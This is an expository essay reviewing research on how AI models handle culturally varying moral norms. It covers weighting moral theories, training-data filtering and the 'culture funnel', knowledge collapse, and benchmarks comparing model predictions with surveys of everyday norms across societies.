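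Under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and calculated consequences where it doesn't, the left room scores 4 and the right room scores 3. So the left room is better under both theories. The starting weights are 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for two-level utilitarianism.

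The robot's computer is too weak to forecast the blockade or work out consequences reliably, so scores that depend on these calculations get a factor of 0.1. These are both theories' scores for the left room and act utilitarianism's score for the right room. The two-level score for the right room keeps a factor of 1 because it comes from a rule about saving lives and needs no forecast.

For the left room, multiplying gives 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to the original 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, it gives 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

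| | Left: weight | Left: score | Right: weight | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories rank going left above going right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such reversals.

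They see this as a version of Simpson's paradox rather than a fault. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where, as they tell it, women had the higher admission rate in every department but the lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the rooms to men and women. The right room gets most of its weight from the theory that gives high scores, much as the men mostly applied to departments that admitted many people.

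The comparison explains the arithmetic well but is a poor defence of the robot's decision. Most people who hear the Berkeley story conclude that the overall rate was misleading and they should look at the departments. By the same reasoning, the robot should look at the theories, both of which favour the insulin.

The result also depends on where the zero falls on each theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, they become 1 and 0. The left room still scores higher by the same margin under that theory, but the totals are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot switches to the left room. A method that gives each action its own weights therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero, which moral theories rarely have.

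### What local weights can and cannot do

The reversal is possible only because the weights differ between the two rooms. Suppose instead that they depend on the place alone, as in the two towns. Then the left room's lead over the right is

$\sum_t w_t(c)\,[\,t(\text{left}) - t(\text{right})\,]$

If every theory prefers the left room, every bracket is positive. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the total must be positive too. In the robot's case both brackets equal 1, so the left room scores exactly 1 higher whatever the local weights are. Varying the importance of each consideration from place to place therefore cannot overturn a preference that every theory shares.

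This helps in the nephew's case. Suppose helping him apply elsewhere scores 0 on fairness and +2 on kinship, while ignoring the brother scores 0 and −1. Helping him apply elsewhere is then better than ignoring the brother in every town that gives kinship any weight. This option also narrows the disagreement about the favour. In the fairness-minded town, it scores +0.6 and the recommendation scores −0.5. The kin-minded town still prefers the recommendation, but only by 1.5 to 1.4. An assistant that doesn't know the local weights could reasonably start by helping him apply elsewhere, which both towns approve of.

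A developer can also use the result as a check. If a model is supposed to adapt only the weight it gives each consideration to the user's country, but it recommends an option that is worse than another on every consideration, something else is affecting its advice.

Szabo and Modgil's contextual features are limits on time and computing power, uncertainty about consequences, new situations that existing rules don't cover, and acts that go beyond what duty requires. None of these is cultural, and most concern how well a theory works in the circumstances. Local opinion would fit more naturally into the starting weights, since these already stand for the share of people who favour each theory, and weights of that kind preserve unanimity. Anyone who made culture a contextual feature would have to explain why living in a particular town makes a theory a worse guide to one act than to another.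 Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people do or should adjust their weights by these formulas.

### Learning contexts from people's judgements

The robot's numbers are stipulated, but Morlat and colleagues tried to learn moral contexts from data with a system called COMETH. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. They recruited 101 people, including 44 from Spain and 35 from France, and asked each to respond to 50 scenarios with blame, support or a neutral answer. That gives about 17 judgements per scenario.

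COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its central act, so that it compares thefts with thefts. Within each act, it groups scenarios that people judged in similar proportions. To do this it measures how far the judgements of a new scenario $S$ are from those of an existing group $C$:

$D(S, C) = \sum_r S(r) \log \dfrac{S(r)}{C(r)}$

where $r$ runs over blame, neutral and support. If the nearest group is closer than 0.12, the scenario joins it. Otherwise it starts a new group, and the system merges groups that become nearly identical. Each group counts as one moral context.

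A language model then looks for short descriptive features that the scenarios in a group share, such as "food for family" among the thefts, and marks which features each scenario has. COMETH learns how much each feature helps predict the group. For a new scenario, it uses the features to choose a group and predicts that most people will give that group's most common answer.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH put the scenario in a group with similar figures and marked the features "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". But the scenario doesn't give the stranger a weapon. If "armed attacker" refers to the stranger, the language model added the fact that would do most to excuse the shooting.

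Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, against about 30% when they asked the same language models directly for a verdict. The gap looks smaller in the detailed results, because much of it comes from models that didn't answer in the required format. With one prompt, Llama 8B gave no valid answers to the euthanasia scenarios, yet its score in the table of matches is 100%. Subtracting invalid answers throughout brings the average for direct questions down to roughly the reported 30%, so the reported figure seems to count them as wrong. COMETH can't fail in this way because it always picks one of the three labels.

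Qwen 80B, the largest of the three models, always used the right format, so it offers a fairer comparison. It matched the majority 44% to 46% of the time when asked directly and 57% to 63% with COMETH. Agreement rose from about a third to about four-fifths on stealing, and also rose on euthanasia and killing to protect. It fell on protest and both kinds of lying, including a drop from just under 60% to between 30% and 40% on lies told to support someone. All three models are weak by current standards, so we can infer little from these figures about how the strongest models would do.

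The results suggest that descriptive features can predict some moral judgements, and a reader can inspect the features and their weights. When the researchers left out the step that learns the weights, the match typically fell to a half or a third of its former level. But a feature that predicts approval needn't be a reason for it. "Late at night" might justify the shooting, allow the farmer's fear to justify it, or merely appear in stories about intruders. Dancy wanted to keep these roles separate, but the weight is the same whichever role the feature plays.

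COMETH's contexts are also circumstances, such as a patient's consent or a hungry family, not cultures. The study pooled its Spanish and French participants, so it can't show whether the two populations weighed the same circumstances differently. And because COMETH forms its groups from verdicts, it has the same problem as the outsider watching the two towns. Two people may both support the farmer, one because she thinks property justifies force and the other because he assumes the stranger was dangerous.

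Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people in several societies the same scenarios and asking what they had assumed. In the nephew scenario, they would first ask whether the recommendation is right, then whether respondents had assumed that anyone else applied, and then whether their answer would change if someone had.

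## Where culturally specific knowledge is lost in training

A model can't give kinship its local weight, or even report what people in the kin-minded town think, unless it has learned something about them. It learns mostly from text, and local knowledge can be lost at several points. People may never write it down, or may write it only on paper. A filter may delete the web page that records it. Even if the page survives, it may be one among billions, and later training may steer the model towards other things. Researchers have counted text at most of these points, but they have much less often traced a model's failures back to gaps in the text, so much of this account is still inference.

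### What never reaches the web

Bengaluru, in southern India, can flood in May after running short of water in March. According to Aeon's *Holes in the web* (2025), an essay by a Cornell University researcher, part of the cause is lost knowledge. For centuries the Neeruganti community managed the city's chain of lakes, controlling the flow of water, clearing silt and advising farmers on which crops suited the year's rain. Then distant dams and borewells replaced the lakes as a water source, and many Neerugantis left for other work. People now restoring the lakes ask the community's elders for advice because the knowledge is oral, exists only in the elders' own language and is mostly missing from the web.

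A model trained on every page of the web would still lack the knowledge that elders hold but nobody has recorded. Nobody knows how much of it there is, because it cannot be counted without a record. It probably includes how to refuse an elder brother without insulting him, which children learn by watching adults and few people would think to write down.

The next gap is between what people write and what is online, and language shares give a rough idea of its size. Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages, is one of the largest sources of training text. The shares below come from Aeon, except Tamil's share of the world's population, which is calculated from its 86 million speakers.

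| Language | Speakers, as a share of world population | Share of Common Crawl | Web share divided by speaker share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 44% | 2.2 |
| Hindi | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| Tamil | about 1% | 0.04% | 0.04 |

English has about eighty times as much text per speaker as Hindi. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, so the imbalance persists. Hindi has plenty of newspapers and books, so part of the shortfall is presumably writing that exists on paper or in places web crawlers don't reach. But many Hindi speakers also write in English, and a count by language leaves out what they write about India in English.

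### What filters remove

Before training on web pages, developers usually run a quality filter, a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference collection, and remove the pages that score low. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. An advice column in a small-town paper could score badly on such a filter even if its author understood local families well.

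Other filters are meant to remove harmful content. The simplest is a blocklist, which rejects any text that contains a listed word, regardless of how the word is used. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the blocklist used to filter C4, a widely used training corpus, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that mention Central Americans and were flagged by at least one filter, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3%, a toxicity classifier 8.1%, and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities 0.4%. The filters differ greatly in which sentences they flag, but these rates don't show how much of all the writing about Central Americans each filter would remove. Some of the flagged sentences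 may come from pornographic pages that sort people by nationality, in which case a model loses little by missing them.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The team had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the error rate for the whole web.

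Filters sometimes remove the most from unexpected groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured how many mentions of named people each of several filtering strategies removed, and Western women lost the most in four cases out of five.

These studies all count the text that filters remove, but none shows that a model knew less as a result. The best evidence that filtering reduces a model's knowledge comes from models that handle images. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that keeping only English captions made a model worse at understanding other cultures and worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups, but raised its scores on Western-centred tests. A developer who used only those tests would have concluded that the filter improved the model.

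### Present but rare

Suppose that 60% of the texts about favourite foods mention pizza, 30% pasta and 10% biriyani. In this example, from Aeon, a model asked for a favourite food a hundred times would say pizza more than sixty times and might hardly mention biriyani. The essay attributes this to training on next-word prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model gets the best score for prediction by matching the 60, 30 and 10, not by exaggerating them. The exaggeration has to come from later training or from the way the application picks words. Many applications use a setting called temperature, $T$, which turns each probability $p_i$ into

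$q_i = \dfrac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, pizza rises to 78%, while pasta falls to 20% and biriyani to 2%. The model retains its knowledge of biriyani, but users will seldom see it in the answers.

Models also underrepresent small countries that share a language with large ones. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without naming a country. They asked in 12 languages and had correct answers for 49 places. In Spanish, the models' answers fitted Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States too often, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. On a scale where 1 is a fair share, a country with ten times the population scored about 0.19 higher. Population accounted for 41% of the variation.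 A Honduran who asks in Spanish what an employer may demand of applicants might therefore get an answer based on Mexican law.

### The culture funnel

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) traces cultural content from one stage of training to the next. The team, at Cohere Labs, used the language model Command A to tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets by subject, task, language, location and whether they had cultural content. Cultural content could be facts and traditions, attitudes, conduct in a particular situation, stereotypes, or a looser "general" category that includes things like prices in rupees.

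| Stage | What the data teach | Items tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (CulturaX) | predicting text | 860,000 | 65% |
| Instruction (Dolci Instruct) | following requests | 1.51 million | 12% |
| Alignment (UltraFeedback) | preferring highly rated answers | 62,000 | 18% |
| Reasoning (OpenThoughts) | working through problems | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The alignment figure is higher than the instruction figure because the two datasets cover different subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction items but only 4% of the alignment items, and few maths problems have cultural content. In the humanities, 49% of the instruction items are cultural, compared with 36% of the alignment items. If the alignment data had the same mix of subjects as the instruction data, and kept its own cultural share within each subject, about 10% of it would be cultural instead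 of 18%.

The same arithmetic helps explain the drop from 65% to 12%. If the pretraining sample had the instruction data's mix of subjects, about 35% of it would be cultural. The shift towards mathematics, science and code therefore accounts for a little more than half of the drop, and the rest comes from declines within subjects. Some of that remainder may be an artefact of the method. The team tagged whole documents from pretraining but only the user's prompts from the later stages, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line request. The pretraining sample also had nearly equal numbers of documents from every language except English, so it doesn't reflect the web's actual mix of languages. But the team left the coding and tool-use sections out of the instruction data, and including them would have made the drop larger.

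People don't agree much on what counts as cultural. Three annotators per language labelled 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both its scripts. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 1 would be perfect. Command A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Labels this noisy can't support fine comparisons between datasets, but the noise could hardly account for the fall from 65% to below 1%. The labels may also miss cultural context that a prompt leaves unstated. The question about the nephew mentions no place or custom, so a tagger could easily label it "no culture".

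Sahu and colleagues also found that India was the most common location in the cultural items of both the pretraining and the instruction data. Even in English pretraining text, India came second at 8%, behind the United States at 18%. Hindi's 0.2% share of the web therefore understates how much a model can learn about India, although what it learns from English text may reflect the people in India who write in English.

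The low shares of cultural content are avoidable. In the Aya Dataset, for which volunteers wrote prompts in many languages, 68% of the items had cultural content. The share in real conversations between users and AI systems was 24%, twice that in the instruction data, so developers are training models on a narrower range of requests than people make.

### Training with the tags

If cultural examples are rare in post-training, tagging the data might help a model learn more from them. Sahu and colleagues trained the base version of the 3.35-billion-weight model Tiny Aya twice on the same 3.1 million examples, once with tags and once without. They put the tags at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. They removed every tag from half of the prompts and dropped others at random, so that the model would learn to supply them itself.

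| Test | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd: is this behaviour acceptable in this country? | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD: everyday local facts | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ: avoiding stereotypes | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM: mathematics | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global MMLU: general knowledge | 44.9 | 47.2 |

The tags improved judgements about behaviour but not knowledge of local facts. This makes sense because the examples were translations of 50,000 English prompts, and the tags added no facts about any place.

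The 8-point gain also depends on how the model answers. When it reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, the tags lowered its NormAd score from 68.6 to 64.7. The same reversal occurred in English, where the tags raised the score from 72.6 to 75.4 for quick answers but lowered it from 70.6 to 66.9 with reasoning. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of this. But the strongest current models usually reason before they answer a hard question, so the experiment offers little support for using tags with them.

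The team also trained a finished version of Tiny Aya on the cultural examples alone, about 15% of the total. This raised its NormAd score by 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points.

### Which countries models fall back on

Post-training also affects which places a model mentions when a question doesn't name one. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?", translated them into 24 languages, and told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly. Another model then extracted the places from the answers.

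The models mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. These countries' share of references ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Japan and the United States dominated the remaining references. Across all the models, Japan came up about 13,000 times in languages other than Japanese and the United States about 9,500 times in languages other than English, while India, in third place, came up fewer than 4,000 times. Japan led in five models and the United States in two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned them equally often. In English, the models named Japan for roughly 27% of the questions, nearly as often as all the English-speaking countries together.

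This finding supports only limited conclusions because the models were told to choose a place. A model that picks Japan as an interesting example of family life won't necessarily advise a user in Lagos by Japanese norms. The eight models are also small or old by now. Still, *CulTrace* (2025) examined the internal workings of two other models answering questions about many cultures, and found that a Llama model defaulted to Japan and a Gemma model to the United States.

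To find out when the concentration arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, in English only. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries, where 1 is perfectly even. Evenness fell in seven of eight pairs, for example from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral 7B. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where it rose from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the post-trained models named more countries in total but gave a larger share of their answers to a few of them.

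OLMo models, whose developers release intermediate versions, show where the change happened:

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction examples | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Nearly all the concentration appeared when the models learned from examples of good answers. Later training changed little and partly reversed it in three of the four models. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to reword the questions for models fresh from pretraining, which can only continue a text.

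Mor-Lan and colleagues found a related pattern in answers to factual questions. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, although overlap between countries' laws and customs would account for only 26%. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution. More often, models gave the correct local answer and added the American one. Post-training increased this American default in every model family tested, but it reduced the bias between countries that share a language. The researchers attribute this to trained models trying to be helpful by listing several countries' answers. A longer list is more likely to include a country like Honduras, but it nearly always includes the United States as well.

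None of this shows that post-training deletes local knowledge. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered green, which is right for the common Japanese kind. The model had the knowledge, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to bring it out. Similarly, a model may be able to describe the kin-minded town's view of nephews on request but still answer a resident's actual question as if they lived in Chicago.

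### What averaging the raters would do

Many writers blame preference training, the part of post-training that uses ratings. The mechanism is easy to work out. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer answer A, which tells the user to refuse the brother, to answer B, which helps with the favour. A common method gives the answers scores that differ by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then trains the model towards high scores while holding it near its original behaviour. If the training runs to completion, the odds of A against B become

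$\dfrac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \dfrac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original probabilities and a smaller $\beta$ means a looser hold. Say three-quarters of the raters prefer A and the model started out indifferent. With $\beta = 1$ it gives A three times out of four, exactly as the raters were split. With $\beta = 0.25$ the odds are 81 to 1, and the view of a quarter of the raters almost disappears. So pooling the ratings does not by itself silence a minority. The loss comes from pushing hard towards the pooled score.

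This is a derivation, not a measurement of what happened to any local norm. The studies of post-training just described compare models before and after whole stages, so they can't isolate the effect of averaging across raters. The OLMo results hint that averaging isn't the main cause of the favourite-country effect, since the concentration appeared before preference training. This is little evidence about moral questions, where raters disagree for different reasons. The raters may also not be people. For example, an AI model produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, the alignment dataset that Sahu and colleagues tagged.

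### Knowledge collapse

The losses described so far each happen once, while a model is being built. Andrew Peterson, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that they could also compound, and called the result knowledge collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the steps. Models produce answers near the centre of their training data. People who rely on these models mostly see those answers, which influence what they write. Developers then train the next models on that writing, and the answers become narrower still.

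By this argument, if a model usually recommended that the uncle politely refuse his nephew, users who took its advice would write blog posts about setting boundaries with family, and the next model would learn from those posts. After a few rounds, the view that an uncle owes his nephew a job would be hard to find online, even if plenty of people still held it.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, made the largest test of whether models are in fact narrowing. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Then they calculated

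$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. If a model made 100 different claims equally often, $D$ would be 100. If it made a few of them over and over, $D$ would be much lower.

Diversity had generally risen since late 2022 in every model family except Qwen. A simple version of the collapse argument predicts the opposite. But the most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google results scored 3,110, or 19% more. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Letting models search the web increased diversity, most of all on American topics, probably because the team ran its searches from the United States.

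Wright and colleagues also checked whether the claims for eight countries matched Wikipedia in English or in the local language. English-language knowledge was significantly better represented for five countries, and local-language knowledge for none. The team asked its questions in English, so asking in local languages might give a different result. For local norms, the source of the claims matters more than the overall score, because a model can make a growing number of distinct claims about a country while drawing them all from what outsiders wrote.

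The rise in diversity doesn't refute Peterson, because the feedback may have barely begun, and the study measured models' outputs rather than people's beliefs. Simulations can run the feedback loop faster. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that answers narrow when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself. The paper adds that tools for detecting AI text wouldn't stop a wider version of this narrowing, because a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand still passes on the model's list. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found experimentally that diversity among models lessens the collapse, which suggests that many different models would be safer than a single universal one.

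Economists have proposed a route to collapse that doesn't require models to train on their own output. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them good answers, they make less effort and this shared knowledge shrinks. Eventually the AI gets worse too, because it draws on the same knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is unlikely where curiosity, professional standards or institutional duties keep people working things out anyway. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows that a community has lost knowledge this way. But oral knowledge looks especially vulnerable, because it survives only while people keep asking for it. If Bengaluru's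 lake restorers began to ask a chatbot instead of the Neeruganti elders, no archive would preserve what the elders know.

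## How well current models know and apply local norms

Gaps in the training text matter to the user with the nephew only if they make the advice worse. Researchers check for this in two ways. Some ask a model to predict what people in a named country think, which tests its knowledge. Others ask for the model's own verdict and see whether it changes with the language or the circumstances, which tests whether local norms affect its judgement.

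### Predicting manners in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) is a thorough test of the first kind. It compares four models' predictions with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to produce 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. People rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the average rating in each society, five times per scenario. The study covers manners, which people on both sides of the dispute over values want a model to get right, and does not include scenarios about hiring a relative.

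Within a single society the models did well. Across the 150 scenarios, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87, so they could tell which behaviours people generally accept. It is much harder to predict how societies differ over the same behaviour, and Eriksson and colleagues used two measures for that. The compression ratio divides the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages, both as standard deviations. The correlation between estimates and averages shows whether the model picks out the stricter and the more permissive societies. Here are invented ratings of one scenario:

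| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Society B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Society C | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Compression ratio | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Model 1 has the right pattern but makes the societies look too similar. Model 2 has the right amount of variation and gets the pattern backwards. Model 3 makes the societies look as similar as Model 1 does and also gets the pattern partly wrong. The real models resemble it, except that their correlations are weaker still:

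| Model | Spread, as a share of the surveyed spread | Average correlation with the surveyed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

Random error in the survey explains little of this. After allowing for it, the researchers got a spread of 47% to 54% and correlations of 0.26 to 0.40.

It is tempting to correct the estimates by stretching them, but that would make them worse. If forecasts correlate with the truth at $r$, the forecasts with the smallest squared error have only $r$ times the true spread, because a forecaster who knows little should stay close to the average. For GPT-5 that would be about 27% of the surveyed spread, and its estimates already have 49%. When GPT-5 estimates that two societies differ by one point, the best guess at the real difference is about

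$\dfrac{r}{\text{compression ratio}} = \dfrac{0.27}{0.49} \approx 0.55$

of a point. (The calculation is rough, because both figures are averages over very different scenarios.) So the weak correlation is a more serious fault than the compression.

### Kissing, Arabic and the United States

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation with the survey was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The ranking was much the same for the other models. The survey also asked what an objector would find wrong with each scenario, and the models were most accurate on behaviours that people called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about these differences more explicitly. That explanation would fit the losses in the training data, although 15 behaviours are too few to settle it.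 Many novels and advice columns deal with duties to a brother, so models may know more about those duties than about reading a newspaper, but the survey can't confirm this.

Asking in the local language helped a little. In 16 societies it raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread. The extra spread didn't always reflect more knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled its spread from 41% to 82% of the surveyed figure, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. In two models, using a country's own language made the differences follow the surveyed ones more closely, but the improvement was no larger than the standard error.

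Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the surveyed difference between them. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, their scores ran from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. An assistant that inferred a user's norms from her use of Arabic would do no better.

When the researchers named no country, three models gave answers closest to those they predicted for Americans. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its predictions for Australians, with Americans second. But the default answers matched the actual survey responses of between 3 and 23 other societies better than those of the United States. An American user who doesn't name a country may therefore get advice based on a slightly wrong idea of American norms.

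The models made smaller errors for more developed countries, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how typical a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed in 26 societies where people had rated 120 scenarios about twenty years earlier. Without the 10 scenarios about headphones, whose spread is well known, three models' estimates were unrelated to the measured changes, while Gemini's correlated with them at 0.35.

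### Missing knowledge or a poor question

Eriksson and colleagues can't say whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out, but they can rule out some explanations. The models didn't simply avoid extreme ratings, since their ratings within each society were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey's. Changing the scale to 0–100 made little difference. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) suggests that a model might rank countries backwards because it misreads a reversed scale, but a model that did so here could not have matched the ratings within each society so well.

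The prompts also named the society, so missing context does not explain this result, unlike in the Japanese pumpkin example, where GPT-4o gave the right answer only when the prompt specified the country.

About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and its samples weren't nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students only raised its correlation from 0.28 to 0.30. On three values that nationally representative surveys also measured, such as belief in God, the country averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85. This suggests that a correlation of 0.27 is due, at least in large part, to the models' errors rather than the survey's sampling.

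More reasoning might help. GPT-5 and Gemini reasoned before answering and had the two highest correlations, while GPT-5.4 did not reason and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking switched off. The researchers warn against comparing the models on this basis because the settings weren't equivalent. Researchers should repeat the test on newer models with a large reasoning budget.

Some prompts can make models exaggerate differences between countries instead of compressing them. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models play 300 survey respondents from each country. When the prompt said only where the respondent was born and lived, differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. Adding a detailed invented background shrank them to between 14% and 59%, possibly because the backgrounds took no account of the country.

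The exaggeration can be consistent with Eriksson and colleagues' results, because they asked for a country's average, whereas Chae and colleagues compared the whole range of answers. If 60% of people approve of something in one country and 40% in another, a model that has all 300 respondents from the first approve and all 300 from the second disapprove has turned a modest difference into a total one. A model can also have every respondent in a country give the same answer and still get the country's average wrong. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that such role-played answers, when placed on a map of values, consistently stop short of the target country's position.

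### Whether a model's ethics affect what it reports

People who want a model to have the same values everywhere still need it to report local norms accurately, even when those norms conflict with its values. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, tested whether the values encoded in 12 open models differ from what the models infer about local norms. They began with statements that people in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled as right or wrong, such as "I suffocated the three children tightly". They trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states to distinguish the two groups. The classifier's weights give a direction, $\theta$, that points from wrong to right. In each model's best layer, the classifier labelled 60% to 82% of new statements correctly, against 51% for always choosing the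 more common label.

They then used 1,818 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, from the NormAd benchmark, and asked each model whether the character's behaviour was acceptable. For every story they measured how far the model's hidden state $h$ pointed towards "right":

$\text{alignment} = \dfrac{h \cdot \theta}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert \theta \rVert}$

They also measured how strongly the model leaned towards the wrong answer, using $\log\,[p(\text{no})/p(\text{yes})]$ for acceptable behaviour and $\log\,[p(\text{yes})/p(\text{no})]$ for unacceptable behaviour. If the model's ethics influence its answers about etiquette, it should lean more towards wrongly rejecting acceptable behaviour when alignment is low (a negative correlation) and more towards wrongly accepting unacceptable behaviour when alignment is high (a positive one).

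| Model | Wrongly rejecting: base | Wrongly rejecting: post-trained | Wrongly accepting: base | Wrongly accepting: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | −0.40 | −0.64 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-3 7B | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.30 | −0.29 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

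The pattern is strong in three models and stronger after post-training. In the post-trained LLaMA-2 13B, acceptable stories that the model wrongly rejected scored 1.1 standard deviations lower on alignment than those it accepted. Acceptable norms from North America, Europe and Central Asia had the highest alignment, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest.

But the prompts in this test named no country. In one story, Emily presents flowers to her friend Nadia with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon, but the prompt doesn't mention Lebanon. Without a named country, a model can only fall back on general standards of good behaviour, so its errors are bound to follow those standards. The result therefore describes the models' defaults and doesn't show that ethics override local knowledge.

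A second test is fairer, because its 1,227 multiple-choice questions do name the place. When the post-trained LLaMA-2 13B answered incorrectly, its answer had higher alignment than the correct one, by 0.51 standard deviations. The gap was 0.03 to 0.26 in the other five post-trained models, and results for the base models were mixed. This is some evidence that these models' ethics affect what they report about a named culture, but the effect is usually small.

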